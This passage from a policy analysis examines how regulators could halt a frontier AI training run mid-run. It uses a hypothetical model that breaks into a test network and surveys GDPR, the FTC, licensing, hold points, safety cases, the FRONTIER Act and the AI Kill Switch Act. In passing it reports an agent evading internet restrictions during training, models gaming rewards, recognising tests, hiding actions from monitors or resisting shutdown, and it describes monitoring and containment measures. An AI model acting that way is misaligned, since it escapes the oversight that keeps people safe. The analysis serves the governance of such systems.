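A data protection authority's case against the hypothetical company would be that the training data include personal details of living people and that the company may lack a legal ground for using them. The 6 successful break-ins are irrelevant to that case, so it would be the same on day 30 as on day 1. An employee who reported the break-ins to the authority would give it a reason to worry but no additional power. If the authority banned the processing because of the break-ins, the company could challenge the ban as a misuse of its powers.

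A European authority would also have to show that the GDPR applies. The regulation covers companies outside the EU when their processing relates to offering goods or services to people there, or to monitoring their behaviour there. The company intends to sell in Europe but has no customers yet, so it would probably dispute that it is covered. If it has no European office, it has no lead authority, and any national regulator could act without waiting for the Irish one. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, so the regulator would have to rely mainly on the company's wish to enter the market later.

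If the company obeyed an Article 66 ban, it would probably pause pre-training while its engineers worked out which data they could still use. The ban could last three months, longer than the 70 days left in the run. The pause might give the safety team time to repeat its test. But once the engineers had a new dataset, they could resume from the day-30 checkpoint, with the model's hacking ability intact. Meanwhile the 200 engineers could go on using their copy to write code, unless the authority persuaded a court that the weights are personal data.

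In the United States, the FTC would have trouble showing that the company broke the law merely by copying public web pages for its data. It could instead try to argue that the danger makes the training an unfair practice under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that irresponsible AI development could meet this test, and notes that the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. That argument is easier to make about a product on sale than about a checkpoint that no consumer has used. The FTC would have to persuade a judge, based on one unrepeated test in a simulated network, that continuing to train is itself likely to injure consumers.

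## Permission to train: licences and hold points

To interrupt the hypothetical run on day 30, an official using any of the powers described so far would need a legal reason. A licensing requirement would instead make the company give an agency a reason to let the run continue. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom do not license frontier training, so this power exists only in proposals.

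A licence affects a run in progress only if the licence can end before the run does. An agency that grants a single permission at the start has to decide before there is a model to test, which is the "catch-22" the California Chamber of Commerce complained about in 2024. To avoid this, the agency could suspend the licence when new evidence appears, or license only part of the run at first and decide later whether to extend the licence. Suspension puts some of the burden back on the agency, which has to discover the problem and act. When a licence covers only part of a run, the company has to come back with evidence, and the agency can wait for it.

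### Proposals to license training

Early proposals were vague about runs that had already started. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. The same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework calling for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. A 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, was more specific. It would have created a federal agency to issue permits for work on high-risk models, including training, and given officials emergency powers to stop dangerous work.

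*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes turning Britain's AI Security Institute into a statutory regulator with wide powers over training. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to include shutdown procedures in their applications. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need a separate licence. That threshold is a thousandth of the figure in SB 1047, and a data centre running at exactly that speed would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations.

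A board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of AI models. In a version of the plan written for other countries, ControlAI adds that the regulator could withdraw licences and delete systems if a developer broke certain prohibitions, such as those on building AI that can escape its designated environment or using AI to improve other AI. The board could probably stop a run in progress, because the licences are meant to keep models safe both during and after development. But this is a policy outline, and a statute would have to state that "AI models" includes unfinished ones.

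In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that, unlike their earlier framework, does not require a licence. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The definition of a developer includes a company "taking steps to initiate a training run", so these duties could begin before the model is finished.

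However, the bill prohibits only deployment (giving people outside the company access to the model), and only if the developer has not cooperated with the programme. A developer that cooperated could finish training a model and release it even if it did badly on every test. The penalty for refusing to cooperate is at least $1 million a day. If the hypothetical company withheld its records from day 30 to day 100, it would owe at least $70 million, which is a serious cost for a run of this size but would not oblige it to stop training.

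The bill might lead to licensing later, because it would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommended licensing requirements. It had not become law when a research database collected its text in February 2026. A longer draft from Sen. Blackburn's office contains a title with the same section headings, which suggests that the testing programme has some support beyond the bill's two sponsors.

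### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would stop frontier runs without anyone having to examine them first. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models and further approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The agency could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them. It could also revoke a company's authorisation, which would be a direct way to end a run.

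If the pause took effect on day 30, the hypothetical company would have to stop training regardless of its test results. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it would stop harmless runs as well as dangerous ones, and the pause would last until the agency finished writing its rules.

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that people could easily modify to match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some existing models meet this definition. If a court agreed, no developer could get permission to train such a model. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, so a company's lawyers might advise it to stop well before the legal limit.

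Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors announced it. It remains in committee and will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to revive it then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats are about to take control of both chambers, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but President Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

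### Amodei's fifth principle

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but one of his November principles resembles a licence. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out compulsory tests.

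This goes further than the bill Anthropic had been offering lawmakers a month earlier. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The hypothetical company could continue training, because the power would cover only release and use. Casar thought even the November principles were too weak. He wrote that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, according to Common Dreams.

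### Fixing a hold point by compute or capability

A hold point is a stage, fixed in advance, beyond which a run may not continue without approval. Hold points based on compute are the simplest to administer. The company counts its operations, stops at the agreed total and gives the agency a checkpoint to test. In the hypothetical case, both sides would know well in advance that the run would reach 10^26 operations on day 50, so the agency could have testers ready and the company could schedule maintenance or other work for its chips.

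The law would have to define which operations count. When hardware fails and engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, for example, the company performs some operations twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use this example in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* to show that compute is harder to measure than it seems. They also ask whether a developer should count the compute it uses to generate artificial training data. These questions matter a great deal when the answer determines whether a law applies at all, but less for a hold point, because counting everything would only bring the test forward by a few days.

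A hold point based on capability stops the run when the model can do something specified in advance, such as break into a defended network without help. This is closer to the danger itself, but someone has to run the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have an incentive not to look for them. They add that a model's capabilities are hardest to judge during training and may not be settled until it ends. It is probably best to use both kinds of hold point. The company would have to test the model when training reached a fixed amount of compute, and the results would determine whether training could continue.

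Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have suggested a different measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes their proposal, under which companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each capability threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout pre-training without designing a special test.

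But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking during reinforcement learning without reaching the next threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. An agency would have to run its own measurements before it could rely on perplexity to stop a developer.

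Amodei's proposed waiting period is a hold point on use. After training a model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build more capable ones. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the period to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The rule would not interrupt the main training run. It might also not cover the 200 engineers in the hypothetical case, unless the law applied to unfinished models too.

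### Safety cases as a condition of continuing

At a hold point, the company needs a way to show that it should be allowed to continue. The usual proposal is a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that a system is safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Most discussion of safety cases for AI concerns deployment, but Anthropic has also applied the idea to training. It thinks a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying a model causes a catastrophe.

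For reinforcement learning, a company might argue that its model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt to do so, and that the run would stop before the attempt succeeded. It would need evidence for each claim. For example, it could have its strongest models attack the test environment and report how often they escaped.

OpenAI published similar guidelines on 29 September 2026, nine days after one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* groups the recommendations under alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also set limits on how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and not proceed with a run that exceeds them. They should use checkpoints from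 frontier runs to look for weaknesses in the test environment. A live monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, and OpenAI presented safety cases as "an aspirational north star", which is weaker than a rule that a run must stop if the company cannot make its case. OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

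OpenAI had already used a kind of hold point in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Meanwhile, it trained and tested smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This suggests that a company can gather useful evidence for a safety case without continuing the run.

OpenAI's own staff decide whether a model passes these reviews. An internal advisory group may examine their decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. A statute would turn such a review into a legal hold point only if it gave the decision to someone outside the company and kept the run stopped until that person agreed.

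OpenAI has been reluctant to support such a power. In June it proposed compulsory evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, but specified that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). In September Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that the company wanted mandatory national rules based on capability. Altman and Brockman's later proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Unless someone can refuse permission, a developer required to prove that its safeguards are adequate could submit a report and proceed even if the report failed to prove it.

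It is also unclear how convincing a safety case can be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described the method as at an early stage and warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI still doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If a law demanded that level of rigour, perhaps no company could pass a hold point, and the licence would become a ban. But a hold point would not stop anyone if the agency accepted any well-written argument.

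### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most licensing proposals use training compute to decide which models need a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a poor measure of danger. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Models like o1 also improve when given more computing power to work through a question after training, and a threshold for training compute does not count that extra computing power.

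They propose regulating large AI companies instead. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. They compare this with financial regulation, which often applies to a whole institution because its products change quickly and one failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky. A company-wide regulator could also deal with dangers that do not come from a single model, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of a secret algorithm.

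This is a good way to decide whom the law covers, and it would reduce the incentive to keep a run just below a compute threshold. But the regulator would still need to know when to examine a run and what would justify stopping it. If its only power were to suspend the company's licence, it might have to shut down safe products to stop one dangerous run. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the regulator's specific powers open, so a legislature could adopt their trigger and add hold points for individual runs.

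A high spending threshold could also miss a dangerous run, because a company could pay for the hypothetical run several times over without spending $1 billion in a year. Anthropic's June framework has a similar gap because it combines the compute and spending tests. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A legislature could close the gap by covering any company that met either the compute test or the spending test.

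### Entrenchment, weak reviewers and delay

Licensing could protect established companies from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). High licensing thresholds would spare most start-ups, and the established companies that train the largest models would bear most of the cost of stopping at hold points. But a start-up would need a licence once it grew large enough to compete with them.

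Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint safety standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If a licensing agency simply adopted that body's standards, newcomers would have to meet requirements designed by their competitors. The agency could instead use the companies' technical work but decide for itself what a licence required.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could stop it. Those officials may be too few, as in the EU's small evaluation unit, or may not know enough to judge a half-trained model. An agency could rely partly on licensed private testers, or on the independent evaluators who already work inside some companies. They would know a run better than an official who first saw it at a hold point, though an evaluator who depends on the company for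 work might hesitate to recommend stopping the run.

Even a competent agency could in effect ban training by working slowly. Three hold points of 30 days each would add 90 days to a 100-day run. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A deadline would prevent an endless wait, but the law would have to specify what happens if the agency misses it. OpenAI's June proposal would let a company release its model if CAISI had not finished evaluating it in time. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers pointed out that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. But if training runs stayed paused after every missed deadline, an understaffed agency could block all frontier training without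 making a decision.

A reasonable compromise would depend on why the run had stopped. At a routine compute hold point, the company could continue if the agency missed its deadline. After a dangerous test result, the run would stay stopped until the agency decided, and the company could ask a court to order a prompt decision.

### Two hold points in a 100-day run

Suppose the hypothetical company needs a licence with two hold points. It must stop at 10^26 operations, which it reaches on day 50, so that the agency can test a checkpoint. It must also stop immediately if a checkpoint breaks into a defended test network without human help in more than a quarter of at least 20 attempts. The agency has 14 days to make each decision, and the compromise above applies if it misses a deadline.

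The result on day 30 meets the second condition, because the model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. The company has to stop the run, save a checkpoint and report the result. It may not continue on the grounds that its staff doubt the test environment, but those doubts are a reason to repeat the test, and to do so quickly, since each idle day costs the company more than $1 million.

If the team finds a fault and the model then fails nearly every attempt on a repaired network, the agency could let the run resume within a few days. If the model keeps breaking in, the company would have to make a safety case. The run is probably still in pre-training, when the model only processes data, so the company could argue that continuing this stage is safe if it protects the weights well against theft. The agency might accept this and let the run continue to 10^26 operations, but withhold permission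 for reinforcement learning. The agency would need a separate licence condition to stop the 200 engineers from using their copy.

The company might instead decide that the test was faulty and report nothing. That would break the law, but the run could continue for another 20 days and add 4 × 10^25 operations before the agency tested a checkpoint on day 50. The compute hold point therefore limits how long the company can hide the problem.

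If the agency approves the run on day 50, half of the planned training remains, with no other scheduled stop. That half probably includes all of the reinforcement learning. A hold point at the start of reinforcement learning would be more useful than one at 10^26 operations, because the agency could examine the test environment and the model before the model began using tools.

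## Emergency orders in the bills before Congress

Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a developer could start training without a licence or any other permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop the work if it became dangerous enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

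Of the two bills, only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets an official suspend a model's development. But it probably would not cover the hypothetical run on day 30, when the run is still below the bill's size threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a company's first model during training. Neither bill is law, and both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### What the Secretary could suspend

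Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model if the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "development", but the word ordinarily includes training. A company could argue that it excludes training here, because section 9 lists "development, training, evaluation, or release" as separate items. That argument would probably fail, because section 8 orders also cover models altered by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are forms of training.

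An order could be limited to particular people, purposes or means of access, and could depend on whether the company had certain safeguards in place. In the hypothetical case, the Secretary could let pre-training continue, take the coding tool away from the 200 engineers, and prohibit reinforcement learning until the company had checked its test environment. A blanket ban on internal use would be a mistake, because it would also stop the safety team from repeating its test.

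The Secretary could not order the company to delete the model, since deleting it is neither suspending nor restricting its use. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk can arise from a company's "storage" of a model, but storage is not one of the activities the Secretary may suspend. If officials feared that spies would steal a checkpoint, the Secretary could prohibit further training until the company improved its security, but could not directly order the company to protect the copy it already had.

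### When a risk is imminent

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a company's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count toward that amount.

The model must also contribute to the incident in one of these ways:

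- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An "imminent catastrophic risk" means "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is a long way off. A company training a model that has a material chance of causing a disaster next year is arguably creating a present risk. On this reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, because every risk that exists is present. A judge might instead ask whether the disaster itself could happen soon.

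The choice matters a great deal during pre-training, when an attack by the model is not imminent. If the disaster has to be close, the Secretary could rarely stop pre-training, and would have to base an order on how staff were using the checkpoints or on a threatened theft. If only the risk has to be present, the Secretary could act because of what the finished model would be able to do. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the definition.

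The size of the harm is also a difficulty in the hypothetical case, because breaking into one ordinary corporate network would not usually cause $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have to argue that the same skill could shut down a hospital system or break into many companies in a single attack. The Secretary would also need "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define.

### From a provisional order to a final one

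The Secretary would have to begin with a provisional order, because a final order is possible only while a provisional one covering much the same activity is in force. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must first notify the company and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. In that case, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and promptly afterwards offer the company a chance to fix the problem. Since every order under section 8 concerns an imminent risk, a Secretary who wanted to act quickly could often find grounds for skipping the notice.

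The calendar below starts on the day the Secretary serves the order on the company and applies if both sides use all the time they have.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four congressional committees |
| 10 | The company's deadline to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline to hold the hearing and decide |
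| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

Some of these dates can come sooner. If the company requests a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 15, the provisional order lapses on day 22, seven days after the decision. If the company does not request a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the 10 days have passed. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

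Delay by the government would favour the company. Once the company has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the case. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and training can resume. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order against the same activity without "materially different" facts. A second test with the same result might qualify, but the company would argue that it only confirmed what the Secretary already knew. A Secretary who forgot to renew a final order would have the same problem.

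Each order must describe what creates the risk, what the company has to stop and by when, and the criteria for lifting the restriction. If the company could make the activity safe, the order must also describe how. Most orders under section 8 would therefore be hold orders. The Secretary must rescind an order once the company meets the criteria or the imminent risk has passed. The company can also apply for rescission, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. A company that had already found and repaired a fault in its test environment could find this quicker than a hearing.

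A final order also requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk in question, the finding has to include a technical assessment that uses them. This creates a bad incentive, because the department could skip the assessment by not publishing methods.

A provisional order that left the hypothetical company's chips idle for 45 days would cost it more than $45 million. A halt until day 135 would last longer than the 100-day run itself, although the company might be able to use the chips for other work. Until the Secretary issued a final order, no court could lift the provisional one except on constitutional grounds, and it is unclear whether Congress can delay review this way.

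### Copies, cloud providers and penalties

An order would bind the company, its affiliates and its successors, as well as anyone else who knew about the order and helped the company break it. This could include a cloud provider that kept the company's chips running. Unlike SB 1047, section 8 would give a provider that knew about an order good reason to cut the company off.

Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover any model made by modifying the weights of the one it named, including the fine-tuned copy that the 200 engineers are using. It would cover a distilled model, meaning a new model trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, only if the company developed it after the Secretary served the order. A model distilled the week before would not be covered, and the Secretary probably could not name it in the order unless it was large enough to be a frontier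 model itself. The order should also name earlier checkpoints. Otherwise, the company could return to the one from day 20 and argue that it was not a modified version of the day-30 model.

Each violation of an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. For the hypothetical company, the maximum is several times what it would lose by leaving its chips idle. The Attorney General could also go to court, and the judge would have to order compliance if the company had violated the order or was about to. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison, so an executive could not treat the fine as another cost of training.

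### The 72-hour referral

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license private inspectors, called independent verification organisations. If an inspector found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk because the company's controls were inadequate, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. That period would begin with the inspector's finding, and engineers might have known about the test result behind it for weeks by then.

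Only a "very large" developer would need an inspector, meaning a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The hypothetical company could spend well over $100 million on its run and still fall far below both thresholds.

Even at a very large developer, the inspector might not learn of a test in time. Its assessment is supposed to be ongoing, and it could ask for any records it reasonably needed, but its reports could be up to six months apart, longer than the whole hypothetical run. It would have to send an extra report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities had invalidated its earlier conclusions, but this would help only if it was following the tests closely.

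The bill's legal protection for inspectors might also discourage them from reporting dangers. It would shield them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, but it would not clearly cover a suit by a developer that lost money because of a false alarm. An inspector could cite its duty to refer imminent dangers in its defense, but a clearer immunity would be better.

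Smaller frontier developers would have to report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm, but the Secretary could act only on very large dangers. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident, but on day 30 the hypothetical model has only tried to reach a machine outside the limits of a test, and the company could reasonably deny that it lost control.

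Members of the public, probably including employees, could also report an incident confidentially, but the bill would not protect employees from retaliation. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which the House sent to committee in May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### A run that has not yet reached the threshold

The bill defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. The hypothetical run will not pass that threshold until day 50, so the company would argue that until then the Secretary has no frontier model to suspend.

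SB 1047 made this argument hard to win because it imposed duties before training of a covered model began. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. The government's best point is that a "frontier developer" includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can qualify before training is complete. The government could add that a power to suspend development would be much less useful if it applied only after 10^26 operations.

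The company would answer that the Secretary could still stop the second half of its run, along with later work on models already above the threshold. It could also point out that section 8 imposes criminal penalties, and that American courts tend to interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The company probably has the stronger argument, although a judge might be reluctant to let a dangerous run continue for 20 days because of a verb tense.

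The model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The company has not released it, but the 200 engineers are using a copy to write code. If they work in several states, or the code goes into something the company sells, the government could argue that this is use in commerce. If the company only trained and tested its checkpoints, it could argue that the bill did not cover the model at any size. That argument would have some support, because American courts usually interpret "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce".

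The bill counts the original training together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so any further training of a model that has already passed the threshold of 10^26 operations would be covered from the first step. A run that starts from random weights starts its count from zero, so it would not be covered until it passed the threshold. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

Commerce could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill would let the department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Congress could close it by covering any model that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. The gap is less serious if reinforcement learning comes late in the run, since the Secretary's power would then begin before the model started to act. But the Secretary would still have no power over the first 50 days of pre-training or anything the engineers did with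 their copy in that time.

### The only federal route

Section 8 would also be the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a company's work on a frontier model on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. Any unauthorised restriction would be unenforceable, and the company could sue.

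The FRONTIER Act's bar on using export law to deal with an imminent catastrophic risk looks like a response to the export-control letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the letter prompted lawmakers from both parties to ask what its legal basis was. If the Act had been in force, Commerce would have had to meet the tests and deadlines in section 8 to act on such a risk.

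But the rule depends on why the government acted. Commerce could still use the export rules by saying that it was worried about foreign military users, not a catastrophe. The bill partly addresses this by covering any action taken "in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a company could try to prove the real reason from officials' emails and public statements. The government would keep all its older powers for dangers too small to count as catastrophic, so officials might, oddly, face fewer legal obstacles when dealing with a smaller danger.

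Another part of the bill could support a slower kind of halt. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce this duty. If a company's framework committed it to pause training after a particular test result, a judge could enforce that commitment. The rule making section 8 the only federal route probably would not prevent such a lawsuit, because it would be about a broken commitment. The company would write its own conditions, as under SB 1047, but Commerce would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

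### What states could still do

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

A state order to halt training does not clearly fall within any of these areas. But the auditing clause also covers any rule requiring developers to get "approval" for training because of catastrophic risk, which would rule out a state licence with hold points. A state could probably still require developers to be able to shut down their models, as SB 1047 would have done, because that duty involves no disclosure, audit or report. It could also use general laws that do not target AI developers, such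 as its emergency powers.

State officials would depend on the federal system for information. An attorney general who opted in would receive companies' incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules on reporting and safety frameworks, but only the Secretary could issue emergency orders.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill applies to AI systems that companies already sell. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers a company only if it operates a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers that system to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The hypothetical company would meet only the cost requirement. Read strictly, the revenue requirement could exempt even a released model until the following year, because a new model has no earnings from the year before. DHS could avoid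 this by treating all versions of a product as one system, or by changing the definition, since the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule every year.

DHS could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened, but it would not need to prove as much harm as the Commerce Secretary would. Unintended behaviour by an AI system would be enough if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Some incidents would count even if they caused no damage, such as a system resisting an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended.

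The bill does not treat any of these events as a covered incident if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-ins on day 30 took place inside a test, so they would not be covered even if the bill applied to the company. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast asked whether the bill would cover even an intrusion like that one.

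After a covered incident, DHS could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill's examples are the four shutdown capabilities that companies would have to maintain, such as stopping inference. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include stopping training. The strongest case for interrupting training would involve reinforcement learning on a model that already earned enough to be covered. Reinforcement learning is not structured testing, so it would be a covered incident if the model hid its actions from a monitor during training. An order to stop inference would then also stop the training, though it would not necessarily stop pre-training.

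A company would have more trouble ending a DHS order than one under the FRONTIER Act. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The orders would have no expiry date, and DHS would not have to say what a company must do to get one lifted. The fine for disobedience could reach $20 million a day, twice the figure in the FRONTIER Act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would be reversible.

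Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason it is "very unlikely" that the government could use a law like this immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The reporting deadline supports his view, because a company would have 15 days to tell DHS about an incident, and the hypothetical run adds 3 × 10^25 operations in that time. DHS could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way, but it would still have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first.

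The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, so a DHS order based on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable. DHS could say it was responding to a past incident, which would be easier to believe after a small incident than a large one. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act second, a judge might decide that it overrode the restriction in section 8. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by adding a cross-reference.

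### Where the bills stand

Both bills went to committee on the day their sponsors introduced them. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A few days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

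Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill, and on 19 November she published a summary of a new version that would displace only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". The answer could matter for a state that gave its own officials the power to stop training.

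Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build other AI systems. Citing Politico, they say that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

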